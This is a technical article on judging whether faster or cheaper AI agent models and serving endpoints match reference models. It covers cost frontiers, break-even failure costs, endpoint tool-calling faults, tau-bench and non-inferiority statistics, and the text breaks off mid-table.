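Browser Use has since made the newer BU 4.0 its default model, but in late November the October results were still the latest on its *Benchmarks* page. Browser Use's *Changelog* also announces BU Ultrafast without giving a score. Zunic describes it as GPT-6 Luna at low effort on a faster service tier. GPT-6 Luna at low effort scored 36.2 points in BrowserCode, which is a reason to test BU Ultrafast before relying on it, though it may do better in Browser Use's harness.

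### The accuracy-cost frontier

Charts of score against cost often include a line called the accuracy-cost frontier, or Pareto frontier. A setting is on the frontier if no other setting is better on score or cost without being worse on the other. Anyone who cares only about score and cost can ignore the settings below the line.

BU fast is on the frontier of the October results because no other setting scored higher at 11 cents or less. For 1 cent more, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 at low effort scored 74.0. Claude Fable 5.1 is far below the frontier, because BU fast scored slightly higher at about a fiftieth of the cost.

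A frontier based on two quantities, such as score and cost, can leave out a setting that is best on a third, such as time. DeepSeek's model at its highest effort scored 75.0 for $0.22, so GPT-6.1 Sol at low effort, which scored 74.7 for $0.75, falls below the frontier. But Sol took 4.6 minutes, among the shortest times in the list, so someone waiting for the answer might well choose it.

Small differences can also decide which settings are on the line. With 180 tasks, the 95% interval for the 6.1-point gap between Terra and BU fast could extend up to 8.8 points either way, so even that gap could be due to chance. *AssistantBench Leaderboard*, from Princeton University, has a more extreme example from 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored 38.8% at a cost of $15.15, and GPT-5 scored 35.2% at $41.69, which puts GPT-5 below the frontier. The suite has only 33 tasks and each model ran once, so the 3.6-point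 gap equals about one task. The listed costs also leave out discounts for cached input, and including them could change the order of two models with similar costs.

A buyer can sometimes do better than a single setting on the line by splitting tasks between two models. Randomly sending half the tasks to DeepSeek's model at its highest effort and the other half to Terra would cost $0.74 and score 77.0 on average, which is one cent cheaper and 2 points higher than Sol at low effort.

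### How much a failure has to cost

Choosing between two models on the frontier requires an estimate of what a failure costs. The expected cost of a task is then

expected cost = price per attempt + (1 − success rate) × cost of a failure

Setting the expected costs of the two models equal gives the break-even point:

break-even cost of a failure = (difference in price) / (difference in success rate)

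Suppose a fast model costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, and a reference model costs $1.00 and succeeds 80% of the time. They break even when a failure costs $0.90 / 0.20, or $4.50. If a failure costs $2, the fast model's expected cost is $0.90 and the reference model's is $1.40. If a failure costs $10, the expected costs are $4.10 and $3.00, so the reference model is cheaper.

Price per successful task would give the wrong answer in the second case. It is $0.17 for the fast model and $1.25 for the reference no matter how much a failure costs, because it includes the price of failed attempts but no other losses from failure.

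BU fast is $1.15 cheaper than Terra and scores 6.1 points lower. If the scores were success rates, BU fast would be the better buy unless a failure cost more than about $19. The same calculation gave roughly $100 for Composer 2.5. If the true gap between BU fast and Terra were 15 points, the upper end of the widest interval, the break-even point would fall to about $8. If there were no gap, BU fast would be the better buy whatever a failure cost.

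But these scores include partial credit, so they aren't success rates. Browser Use has also released 200 tasks drawn from its users' real requests, with the same kind of weighted scoring. Yue reports in *How we Made Scalable Long-Horizon RL Environments for Browser Use* that frontier models complete fewer than 10% of these tasks perfectly. A buyer who needs finished work should calculate the break-even point from completion rates on that work.

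The formula also assumes that both models' failures cost the same. An agent that reports it couldn't find a flight does less damage than one that books the wrong one, so a tester may need a separate failure cost for each model.

Sol at low effort costs $0.64 more than BU fast and typically finishes 4.6 minutes sooner. If someone is waiting for the result and their time costs more than about $8 an hour, Sol is worth the extra price even if the two agents are equally good. The time saved has no value for a job that runs overnight.

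### When retries help

The savings from using a cheap model can pay for a second attempt. In the invented example, suppose a free check catches every failure, and a second attempt has the same 60% chance of success as the first. With one retry, the fast model succeeds 84% of the time at an average price of $0.14, so it is both more reliable and cheaper than a single attempt by the reference model. With one retry of its own, the reference model succeeds 96% of the time for an average of $1.20. When both models can retry, the break-even cost of a failure rises from $4.50 to about $8.80. Retries therefore favor the fast model in this example, but the reference model is still the better choice if a failure costs more than $8.80.

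Real attempts at the same task are not independent. Retrying doesn't help on tasks a model always fails, but it can help on tasks the model sometimes solves. Zunic, in *The Benchmark Behind the Benchmark*, reports that GPT-5.5 attempted each of 106 web tasks five times and solved about 89 in each run. It solved 64 of them every time and 104 at least once. A user who could recognize a correct result would therefore get 98% of the tasks done within five attempts. A user who couldn't would not know which attempt to keep, and would get about 84% done.

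Suppose the check in the invented example catches only half of the failures. One retry then raises the fast model's success rate from 60% to 72%, still below the reference model's 80% for a single attempt. Another 24% of tasks end in a failure that the check misses, which may cost far more than a reported failure.

Such failures can be hard to see. Zunic describes an agent collecting listings under $2,000 that sets the filter to $20,000 at step 34 of 160. Every later step looks correct. Browser Use's library uses the same model to do the task and judge the result, which is cheap but may repeat the original misinterpretation. A check also has to come before any action the agent can't undo, because retrying after a mistaken purchase may only buy a second item.

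## Tool calling: the same model on a faster or cheaper endpoint

A buyer who has chosen an open model still has to choose a provider to run it. Each provider's service for a model is an *endpoint*, and more than 20 endpoints may offer the same weights at different speeds and prices. A fast endpoint should match a reference copy exactly, because both run the same model. But *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that in October and early November, 24 of 103 endpoints scored significantly below Artificial Analysis' own copies of the models.

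Serving faults are especially harmful to tool calls because the model must write the function's name and arguments in a strict format that a program can read. Someone reading a chat reply wouldn't mind if a booking number lacked quotation marks, but leaving them out of a tool call can make it fail.

### How serving changes a model's behavior

Many providers store the weights at lower precision, so the server reads less data for each token and runs faster. But a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and rounding the weights to fit can change which token ranks highest. Baseten's *Tool Calling in Inference* warns that providers often prepare the smaller weights using sample text without tool calls, such as news, which can damage tool calling in particular. However, serving a model at 4 bits may not depart from the original if its training allowed for 4-bit weights, as NVIDIA's *Kimi K2 Thinking*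 (2025) reports for that model.

Providers also limit how much text a model can read or write. An agent's history grows with every step, so a short context window can cut off the early instructions. A cap on output can stop the model before it has finished reasoning. One endpoint for the open model GLM-5.3 caps output at 16,384 tokens. The model scored 7.6% on a set of hard academic questions there, compared with 63.6% on the reference.

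The server uses a *chat template* to turn the messages and the list of tools into a single string for the model to read. After the model replies, a parser extracts any tool calls. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes faults in both steps when vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, ran Moonshot's Kimi K2. On 4,000 test requests, the model made 218 valid tool calls on vLLM, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's own service.

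The main cause was a missing marker that should have opened the model's turn. Without it, the model tended to continue the conversation as plain text instead of replying. The template also inserted a fragment of program code into the prompt where an earlier message was empty. The parser expected call labels such as "functions.search:2", so it crashed and discarded the call when the model wrote "search:2". Fixing the template raised the number of valid calls to 1,007 without changing the weights.

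*Speculative decoding*, by contrast, can make a model faster without changing its behavior. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the full model checks them together, which takes much less time than writing them one by one. Suppose the draft model gives token A a probability of 80% and token B 20%, while the full model gives them 60% and 40%. The server keeps a proposed A three quarters of the time (60/80) and always keeps a proposed B. That produces A 60% of the time and B 20%. In the remaining 20% of cases, the server rejects A and writes B instead, so B's total is 40%.

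These are exactly the full model's probabilities. With more than two possible tokens, the server replaces a rejected one by drawing from the tokens to which the draft model gave less probability than the full model did, in proportion to the difference. A poor draft model therefore slows generation without reducing accuracy. Rounding can still make individual runs differ, and a programming error could change the results. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* shows that the company's reference copy of GLM-5.3 uses speculative decoding.

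### The Endpoint Accuracy Index

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the index in August. The company runs the official weights itself, at the precision their maker recommends, and gives the same tasks to this reference copy and to each endpoint. The current version has 500 tool-calling tasks with three attempts at each, 250 hard academic questions with ten attempts at each, and 25 questions about very long documents with 25 attempts at each. That makes 4,625 attempts per endpoint, up from 4,250 in August. Some tool-calling tasks take several turns, so the number of requests is higher.

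Artificial Analysis divides the endpoint's score on each of the three tests by the reference's score and averages the ratios, so 100 means the endpoint does as well as the reference. The table gives the results from November.

| Model | Endpoints | Below reference | Index range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 22 | 0 | 97.5 to 101.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 10 | 67.2 to 99.3 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 22 | 5 | 78.6 to 104.2 |
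| gpt-oss-120b | 16 | 5 | 78.2 to 104.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12 | 2 | 91.0 to 101.5 |
| Muse Spark Open | 5 | 2 | 93.4 to 99.9 |

If all 103 endpoints were as good as the reference, only two or three would score significantly below it by chance. Artificial Analysis attributes nearly all of the low scores to output caps, shorter reasoning, badly handled tool calls, and connections that closed too early. Low precision seems to matter less. The three GLM-5.3 Flash endpoints with 4-bit weights scored between 97.2 and 104.2, and none was significantly below the 8-bit reference.

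An average over three tests can hide a fault that matters for agents. Two Muse Spark Open endpoints returned text arguments, such as booking IDs, as numbers. They scored about 50% on tool calling, against 59.1% for the reference, a relative loss of about 15%. Because they did well on the other two tests, their index, which averages all three, fell by at most 7%. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, some endpoints scored 22% on tool calling in August, against 37% for the reference.

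The other 79 endpoints are labeled "in line with reference", which means only that their difference from the reference isn't statistically significant, not that they match it. The 95% interval extends about 4.3 points either way on average, so an endpoint that scores 97.2 could be 7% worse than the reference. To rule out a 5% loss, an endpoint with an interval of that width would have to score above 99.

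Faster or cheaper endpoints are not necessarily less accurate. These are some of the figures for gpt-oss-120b from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*:

| Provider | Index | Minutes per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | 92 | 0.9 | $0.76 |
| SambaNova | 99 | 3.0 | $0.49 |
| Groq | 90 | 3.7 | $0.32 |
| Google Vertex | 78 | 6.3 | $0.21 |
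| CoreWeave | 100 | 11.0 | $0.07 |
| Together AI | 81 | 16.6 | $0.35 |

CoreWeave is the cheapest of the 15 providers on that page and does as well as the reference. Cerebras is the fastest but scores 8% lower than the reference. SambaNova scores almost as well as the reference and is more than three times as fast as CoreWeave.

An endpoint can be faster partly because it generates fewer tokens. In August, the lowest-scoring endpoints for two of the models generated roughly half as many tokens as the reference, although the testers had requested the same reasoning level. A buyer who timed such an endpoint would mistake the effect of shorter reasoning for faster hardware.

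Providers can often repair these faults. Artificial Analysis compared gpt-oss-120b across providers in 2025, and by 20 August it had updated its results to reflect vendors' fixes (Willison, 2025). OpenAI also published a compatibility test for providers. Because endpoints change, the index lists the date each score was measured.

### Moonshot's verifier for Kimi models

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the test that exposed the vLLM faults, sends 4,000 requests to an endpoint and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service. Each request contains a conversation and a list of tools, and the model can either call a tool or answer in words.

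The verifier measures whether the model calls tools on the same requests as it does on Moonshot's service. For Kimi K2 0905, the official service produced tool calls on 1,274 requests and the repaired vLLM set-up on 1,325, with about 1,086 in common. The overlap is 82.0% of vLLM's calls (precision) and 85.2% of Moonshot's (recall). The verifier combines the two as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

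which gives 83.6%. That sounds poor for a copy of the same model, but when Moonshot repeated the test on its own service, the average F1 was only 84%, because runs of the same model differ. Moonshot therefore accepts any endpoint above 80%. For Kimi K2 Thinking, which runs at a higher temperature, the official service averaged 76% and the threshold is 73%.

Schema accuracy, a separate figure, is the share of tool calls whose arguments have the required form. The table shows selected November 2025 results for Kimi K2 0905.

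| Endpoint | Tool calls | Schema accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 1,274 | 100% | about 84% |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | 80% or more |
| vLLM, run by the tester | 1,325 | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| Baseten | 1,243 | 72.5% | 80% or more |
| Together AI | 1,266 | 72.0% | 80% or more |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

On Groq, the model's tool calls were all well formed, but it too often made them on different requests than it did on the official service. On Baseten and Together AI, the requests where it called tools matched the official service more closely, but some of the calls were malformed. The outlier for the Thinking model was an endpoint from Chutes, where it called tools in 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, compared with 1,958 on the official service.

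Moonshot's perfect schema accuracy comes partly from *constrained decoding*, which its service uses to block any token that would break the format or name a tool the request didn't offer. vLLM had no equivalent for Kimi K2 at the time, and the model sometimes called a tool that had appeared earlier in the conversation but was no longer available. Several commercial endpoints had schema accuracy close to vLLM's, perhaps because they also lacked this safeguard. An open model's benchmark score on its maker's service can therefore depend on safeguards that other providers don't supply.

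Groq responded to such failures in a reply to users on its forum, *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls*. It said that it was working on constrained decoding and that failed calls would meanwhile return an error so that the user's software could try again. Baseten has written that it ranked among the highest for successful tool calls in Moonshot's test, but this doesn't match the November table and may refer to another round. Baseten later ran Moonshot's checks at each stage of building its Kimi K3 endpoint to catch bugs introduced by speed improvements.

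Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* later added checks on images, long mathematical answers and complete coding tasks to the test. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. The paper also reports that many complaints about low scores came from wrong settings, such as the temperature.

### Tau-bench: whole conversations with a simulated customer

Tau-bench, built by the customer-service agent company Sierra, tests whether an agent can carry a case through to the end. A language model plays a customer with a goal and personal details. The agent has company rules and tools for reading and changing a database. If the customer wants to change a flight, for example, the agent has to look up the booking, check whether the rules allow a change, get the customer's consent and make the right update. The checker then compares the final database with the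 one the correct actions would have produced. In some tasks, it also checks that the agent told the customer a required fact.

The first version, from 2024, had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Tau2-bench added 114 telecom tasks, in which the customer also has tools, such as phone settings, and the agent has to explain what to do. Tau3-bench added a banking domain with a large collection of internal documents for the agent to search.

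Small domains give imprecise scores. If a model solves 60% of the 50 airline tasks in one run, the 95% interval extends about 14 points either way. For the difference between two models run separately, the interval extends about 19 points either way, so a fast model could solve nine fewer tasks (18 points) than the reference without a statistically significant difference.

The simulated customer can also cause failures by leaving out a detail or ending the conversation too soon. In other tasks, the recorded answer is wrong or too narrow. Anthropic described an airline task in which the agent was supposed to refuse to change a basic economy ticket. Claude Opus 4.5 found a way to change it within the rules, by first upgrading to a better cabin, but the checker marked this as a failure. When refusal is the right outcome, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that can't make any valid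 tool call may pass. Sierra has corrected airline and retail tasks in later releases, and scores from different releases aren't comparable.

Fireworks' *The Benchmark Gap* presents the company as the fastest provider of the open model Kimi K2.5 and states that its endpoint matched Moonshot's on the verifier. On tau-bench, which can test that claim, the two endpoints scored differently. Fireworks attributes the difference to noise from the simulated customers.

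Each of its tau-bench scores is an average of four runs. If we again assume that two thirds of the variance in a single run comes from the run itself, and that Moonshot's service also had four runs, noise could explain a gap of up to 8 points on 50 tasks if the model solves 60% of them, or up to 3 points on 114 tasks if it solves 90%. Noise could just as easily hide a real loss, so showing that the endpoints match on tau-bench would require a non-inferiority test.

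Some evidence suggests that the choice of endpoint affects tau-bench scores. OpenRouter passes users' requests to many providers. *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026) reports that sending requests only to providers with good tool calling raised scores on tau2-bench and another tool-use suite by 10 to 20%. OpenRouter sells this routing, so it has an interest in the result, but a gain of that size would exceed many of the gaps between competing models.

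By late 2026, the strongest models had little left to gain on the telecom tasks. In *Kimi K3*, the provider Doubleword quotes an Artificial Analysis score of 96% for that model, or about five failures in 114 tasks. In September, Artificial Analysis replaced the banking domain in its main index with a different suite, AutomationBench-AA, according to its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*. It now lists both the telecom and banking tests as legacy evaluations.

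### How small errors add up

A low error rate per call can still ruin many long tasks. If any bad call makes the whole task fail, and errors are independent, then

task success = (accuracy per call)^(number of calls)

Over 30 calls, 99% accuracy per call gives 74% task success and 97% gives 40%, so a 2-point gap per call becomes a 34-point gap per task. Fireworks found that, on its own service, about 1% of the requests that required a tool call ended while the model was still thinking, before it made the call. An agent that makes 30 such requests per task would hit this fault at least once in 26% of its tasks. NVIDIA's page describes Kimi K2 Thinking as stable over 200 to 300 consecutive calls, and at 250 calls, 99% accuracy per call would give only 8% task success.

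By the same formula, if the reference endpoint has 99% accuracy per call and the buyer accepts a loss of 5 points on 30-call tasks, the fast endpoint needs at least 98.77% accuracy per call, a margin of 0.23 points. With 4,000 independent requests to each endpoint, the 95% interval for the difference is about 0.44 points either way, so a test as large as Moonshot's would be too small to confirm a match that close.

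Real agents usually do better than the formula predicts, because when a call fails with a clear error message, the agent can correct the arguments and try again. Suppose a model makes errors on 3% of calls but recovers from four fifths of those errors. Then 0.6% of its calls are fatal, and it completes 83% of its 30-call tasks, more than a model that makes errors on 1% of calls and never recovers.

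Whether software can recover from a failed call depends partly on the endpoint. Groq's change turned failed calls into errors that software could detect. On the launch day of Kimi K2.5, Fireworks' overloaded service instead sent empty replies marked as successful, so users' programs didn't retry.

Errors also cluster in some tasks. Suppose a model makes no errors on 90% of tasks and has a 10% error rate per call on the rest. Its average accuracy per call is still 99%, but it completes about 90% of its 30-call tasks, instead of the 74% expected if every call had the same independent 1% chance of error. But a wrong result stays in the history and can mislead later calls, and accuracy may fall as the history gets longer. Fireworks advises anyone who serves open models to test multi-turn conversations, because most tool-calling failures appear only after several rounds of thinking and tool use.

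Single-call tests can't capture these effects. Moonshot's 4,000 requests come with their histories already written, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. A schema check also passes a correctly formatted refund for the wrong order, an error tau-bench would catch by checking the final database. Single calls are still an easy way to find a broken template or parser, since EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* lets anyone replay Moonshot's public requests against an endpoint. Measuring how many more tasks fail because of the fault requires running whole tasks on both endpoints with the same harness and settings.

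## A worked comparison, from margin to verdict

Suppose a software company uses an agent to fix reported bugs in its 40 code repositories. The agent runs on a reference model that costs $2.00 per attempt and fixes about 70% of the bugs. The maker of a fast model charges $0.50 per attempt and says its model matches the reference. The example is invented, but the method works for any comparison of this kind.

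### Setting the margin

Each bug that the agent fails to fix costs the company about $50 in a developer's time. The fast model saves $1.50 per attempt, so it breaks even when it fails on an additional 3% of the bugs (1.50 / 50), and the company sets the margin at 3 points. If it wanted to keep at least $0.50 of the saving per attempt, it would choose 2 points. If a failure cost $150 instead of $50, the break-even margin would be 1 point.

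A margin chosen from the precision of the test reflects the smallest difference the test can detect, which may be larger than the smallest difference that matters to users. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which compares models that make automated decisions, uses a margin of 2 points partly because its paired comparison couldn't support a smaller one. It advises a smaller margin for users to whom a wrong action is much worse than a human review. Testers can also check whether their verdicts depend on the margin. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) used 3 points and reports that its verdicts would have been the same at any margin from 2.6 to 3.1.

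### Tasks, set-up and order of runs

The company draws its tasks at random from bugs that its developers fixed in the past year, taking more from repositories that had more bugs. Each task consists of the old code, the bug report, and tests that fail on the old code and pass on the developers' fix.

Before any agent runs, the company grades every task twice, once with the developers' fix and once with no change. Nguyen (2026) did this for 580 coding tasks in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*. The developers' fix passed on all of them, but one task also passed with no change, so Nguyen removed it.

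The company plans to keep its own harness, so both models run in it with the same tools, limits and machines, and with enough time and memory that running out of either doesn't affect the result. Someone comparing whole products would instead give each model the harness its maker recommends. Either choice is reasonable if the published result states which one was used. A pilot on 50 other tasks helps find faults in the set-up and check the prices.

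Some set-up faults are hard to notice because they don't visibly affect the score. In Nguyen's first set-up, the model's name on the server contained "gemma4", so the agent software labelled tool results differently from the official set-up. The agent still ran and solved about as many tasks. Nguyen later tested four differences of this kind in 4,620 runs, and none detectably changed the success rate. But removing the model's earlier reasoning from its prompts raised the average time per run from 78 to 137 seconds. A fault like that could ruin a speed comparison without being noticed.

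For each task, the company runs the two models one after the other, in random order, from a single job queue. If it tested the fast model on Monday and the reference model on Friday, a slow server or a changed software package might affect only one of them. Nguyen tested some early agents in separate sessions and then couldn't tell whether differences in the results came from changes to the agent or from the session.

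### Rules before results

Before the first run, the company writes down the margin, the statistical test, the list of tasks, the number of runs and each model's effort level. It also decides that refusals and timeouts count as failures, and that an attempt interrupted by a machine error gets one rerun, whichever model made it. Nobody looks at the scores until all runs have finished, because a tester who checks repeatedly and stops at the first pass gives a bad model several chances to pass.

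Nguyen simulated what happens when testers break such rules. On 200 tasks, an ineffective change to an agent passed Nguyen's test for an improvement at most 0.5% of the time. When the simulated tester dropped the worst tasks after seeing the results, such a change passed 41% of the time.

Afterwards, the company publishes the result, duration and cost of every attempt under anonymous task labels, so that others can repeat the calculation. Singh recommends similar disclosure in a five-line reporting standard: the margin, the paired test, how often the models disagree, how the sample size compares with the one required, and the result for each item. None of the 16 compression claims Singh audited came with item-level results for the tasks the claim relied on.

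### The paired standard error and the pass rule

For each task, the company subtracts the reference model's result from the fast model's. The difference is +1 if only the fast model succeeded, −1 if only the reference did, and 0 if they had the same result. Let b be the share of tasks that only the fast model solved and c the share that only the reference solved. The average difference is then

D = b − c

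The variance of the differences is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. The square is 1 on every task where the models' results split and 0 on every other task, so its average is b + c. Dividing the variance by the number of tasks n and taking the square root gives the paired standard error:

SE = √( [ b + c − (b − c)² ] / n )

When each task is run several times or scored with partial credit, the difference on a task can be a fraction. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the task differences divided by √n.

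The fast model passes the non-inferiority test if

D − 1.645 × SE > −margin

The factor of 1.645 sets the usual 5% threshold, because a normally distributed estimate is more than 1.645 standard errors above the true value only 5% of the time. The left side is also the lower end of a 90% interval, which leaves 5% on each side. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses the lower end of a 95% interval, a stricter 2.5% test that needs about 27% more tasks.

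### How many tasks and runs

The company wants an equally good fast model to have an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call 80% *power*. To pass, the observed difference must be above −margin + 1.645 × SE. If the models are equally good, the observed difference is above −0.84 × SE 80% of the time. Setting these two values equal gives

SE = margin / (1.645 + 0.84) = margin / 2.49

For a 3-point margin, the standard error has to be 1.21 points or less. If V is the variance of the difference on a single task, the number of tasks is

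n = 2.49² × V / margin²

| Design | V | Tasks | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks for each model | 0.42 | about 2,900 per model | 2,900 |
| Same tasks, one run each | 0.20 | about 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Same tasks, four runs each | 0.08 | 550 | 2,200 |
| Claim about one fixed suite, 11 runs each | 0.015 | 100 | 1,100 |

At 70% success, each model's results have a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the models run on separate tasks, the two variances add up to 0.42. If they run on the same tasks, and one succeeds where the other fails on 20% of them, the paired variance V is about 0.20. This is realistic because Wang found that the paired variance is usually close to p(1 − p), which is 0.21 here.

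The third row assumes that each model's results on the same task have an average variance of 0.08 between runs. The two models therefore contribute 0.16 of the 0.20, and the other 0.04 comes from tasks that suit one model better. Four runs reduce the 0.16 to 0.04, so V falls to 0.08. This design takes fewer tasks but more attempts, which makes sense when writing a task costs more than running it. The calculation adapts Miller's formula for detecting a difference between models. Miller concludes from a worked example that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions.

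If the claim covers only a fixed suite, the 0.04 term drops out of the standard error because the tasks are not a sample. With 100 tasks and K runs of each model, the standard error is √(0.16 / (100 × K)), which falls to 1.21 points at 11 runs. If the claim covers new tasks of the same kind, even unlimited runs on those 100 tasks would leave a standard error of √(0.04 / 100), or 2 points, so the smallest margin the suite could support would be 5 points.

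Under the same assumptions, one run of each model on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified supports a 5-point margin, and five runs of each support a 3-point margin. One run of each on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 supports a margin no smaller than about 12 points.

All these figures assume the models are equally good. If the fast model is really 1 point worse, only 2 points separate it from the margin, and the paired design with single runs needs about 3,100 tasks. If the model is 2 points worse, the same design needs about 12,400.

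The required number also depends on how often the models disagree. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of a model scored within 0.6 points of each other on 1,000 maths questions but disagreed on 17.7% of them. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 questions. That is too few for the 80% power Singh intends, because the calculation applies the one-sided formula above to a two-sided equivalence test. An equal model can fail that test in either direction, so 2,730 questions give only about 60% power.

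The company chooses 1,400 tasks with one run of each model, at a cost of $3,500 in model fees.

### When a suite is too small for these formulas

If a model solves all 20 tasks in a benchmark, the ordinary standard error is zero, and the 95% interval runs from 100% to 100%. If it solves 18, the interval runs from 77% to an impossible 103%. These intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies treating an average as normally distributed. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested such intervals on simulated benchmarks with known success rates. With 100 tasks, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer tasks.

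For a single success rate, the *Wilson interval* works better. With z = 1.96 for 95%, its centre and half-width are

centre = ( p + z² / 2n ) / ( 1 + z² / n )

half-width = z × √( p(1 − p) / n + z² / 4n² ) / ( 1 + z² / n )

For 20 successes in 20 tasks, this gives a range of 83.9% to 100%. A simple Bayesian interval gives 83.9% to 99.9%. To calculate it, we assume at first that every success rate is equally likely, update those probabilities with the results, and take the middle 95%.

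In a paired comparison, the number of split tasks, which only one of the models solves, matters more than the total. Suppose two models have identical results on all 30 tasks. The paired standard error is then zero, and the fast model would pass at any margin. But if only the reference could solve 9.5% of tasks of this kind, a sample of 30 would still include none of them about one time in twenty. Ruling out a 3-point shortfall at the same one-in-twenty risk would take at least 99 tasks without a single one that only the reference solved.

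For small paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method. It simulates many possible pairs of success rates, along with how strongly the two models' results are correlated, and gives more weight to the combinations that fit the data. Their simulations somewhat favour Bayesian methods, because the true rates are mostly drawn from the same distribution that the methods assume. When Bowyer and colleagues changed that distribution, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the normal ones.

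Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than their paper's title suggests. They agree that normal intervals work for benchmarks with many questions, which is where Miller recommends them. But they decline to name a cut-off, and they argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use at any size. Wang treats anything above 100 questions as moderately large. The company has about 280 split tasks, so the choice of interval makes almost no difference.

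### Resampling, and tasks that are related

A common alternative to a formula is the *bootstrap*. The tester draws a new sample of tasks from the suite, allowing repeats, recalculates the difference between the models, and does this thousands of times. The lower bound is the value that 5% of the results fall below. Each draw has to take a whole task with all its attempts by both models. In the design with 550 tasks and four runs, drawing the 2,200 pairs of attempts separately would understate the standard error, giving 0.95 points instead of 1.21. The bootstrap doesn't solve the problem of small suites, and its intervals were also too narrow in the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues.

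Tasks can be related too. Bugs from one repository may all depend on whether a model understands the same unusual library. If each source, such as a repository, supplies V tasks, the variance grows by roughly the *design effect*

1 + (V − 1) × ρ

where V now stands for the number of tasks per source and ρ is the correlation between results on tasks from the same source.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much precision a benchmark score loses when its questions share sources. On a set of school maths questions built from templates, the score on 100 questions had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each question came from a different template and 9.2 points when all 100 came from ten templates. The effect was smaller for repositories on SWE-bench Verified, where 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn at random.

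The usual corrections fail with so few repositories. When Qiu resampled whole repositories, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one. Qiu then estimated ρ from ten earlier systems' public results and widened the intervals to match, after which they contained the true score about 95% of the time. But Qiu studied the scores of single systems, and some of the repository effect should cancel when two models attempt the same tasks.

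The company avoids this problem because it tests on all 40 of its repositories and wants to know only about them. If the fast model's maker quoted the result as evidence about software in general, the 40 repositories would be a sample, with 35 tasks each. Even a ρ of 0.01 would then raise the required number of tasks from about 1,400 to more than 1,800. For this situation, *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a non-inferiority test that calculates the standard error from whole groups of related cases.

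### Testing several models and reporting the best

Suppose the maker has ten versions of its fast model, each worse than the reference by exactly the margin. Each has a 5% chance of passing. If the tests were independent, at least one version would pass about 40% of the time. Using the same reference runs for all ten makes their results correlated, which lowers that figure somewhat.

One remedy is a stricter threshold. Dividing the 5% by ten keeps the overall risk at 5% but requires almost 90% more tasks. Holm's method is slightly less strict because it relaxes the threshold after each success. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* tested 4-bit versions of code models at four sizes. At three of those sizes, the Holm-adjusted p-values were 0.051, below 0.001 and 0.051, so two narrowly missed the 5% threshold.

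The other remedy is to choose the best version on one set of tasks and test it once on another. Nguyen did this three times with modified agents. The winners led the unmodified agent by 6.2, 1.0 and 5.2 points on the first set. On new tasks, the differences were −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 points. Nguyen estimates that the best of five variants no better than the original would, by chance, lead it by an average of 2.4 points on the first set.

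### A real comparison of small coding agents

Nguyen's agents ran on Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, in a competition to fix issues in public Python projects. The largest tests of modified agents used 128 tasks from 19 repositories. The unmodified agent (the baseline) and a modified one (the candidate) worked from the same job queue. Each made four attempts at every task, for 512 runs per agent per session. A session took about three hours on a workstation with one graphics processor.

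The baseline solved 103 of its 512 runs in one session and 97 in another, a difference of 1.2 points. Nguyen uses the variation between attempts at the same task to estimate a standard deviation of 1.44 points for the difference between two agents.

On these 128 tasks, that precision would be enough to test a margin of 1.44 × 2.49, or about 3.6 points, with 80% power. A 3-point margin would require six attempts per task instead of four. But the baseline succeeds in only about 20% of its runs, so a loss of 3.6 points would be nearly a fifth of its successes. The standard deviation is small partly because, in eight attempts at each task, the baseline never solved 83 and always solved 10, leaving only 35 with mixed results.

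A claim about other repositories needs a wider margin. The third candidate solved 118 runs against the baseline's 97, a lead of 2.9 standard deviations if we count only chance variation between runs. Nguyen decided in advance to treat repositories as the unit of analysis and to require a p-value of 0.025 or less. The p-value was 0.04, so Nguyen reports the improvement as not confirmed. The published test statistic implies a standard error of 2.1 points, which would support a margin of just over 5 points. The same calculation for the second candidate gives a standard error of only 1.1 points, less than the estimated variation between runs alone, so standard errors estimated from 19 repositories are evidently rough.

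The study also compared E4B with the larger Gemma 4 31B on 26 tasks, though on different machines and with different agents. E4B took 64 seconds per attempt and the larger model 226, but E4B solved 12.8% of its attempts and the larger model 38.5%. E4B's speed advantage was therefore much smaller per solved attempt, at 496 seconds compared with 589 for the larger model.

### Three possible outcomes

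The table shows three results the company might get. In each, the reference model fixes 980 of the 1,400 bugs, and the two models' results differ on 280. Differences and intervals are in percentage points.

| Solved only by fast model | Solved only by reference | Difference | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 145 | −0.7 | −2.7 to +1.3 | match shown |
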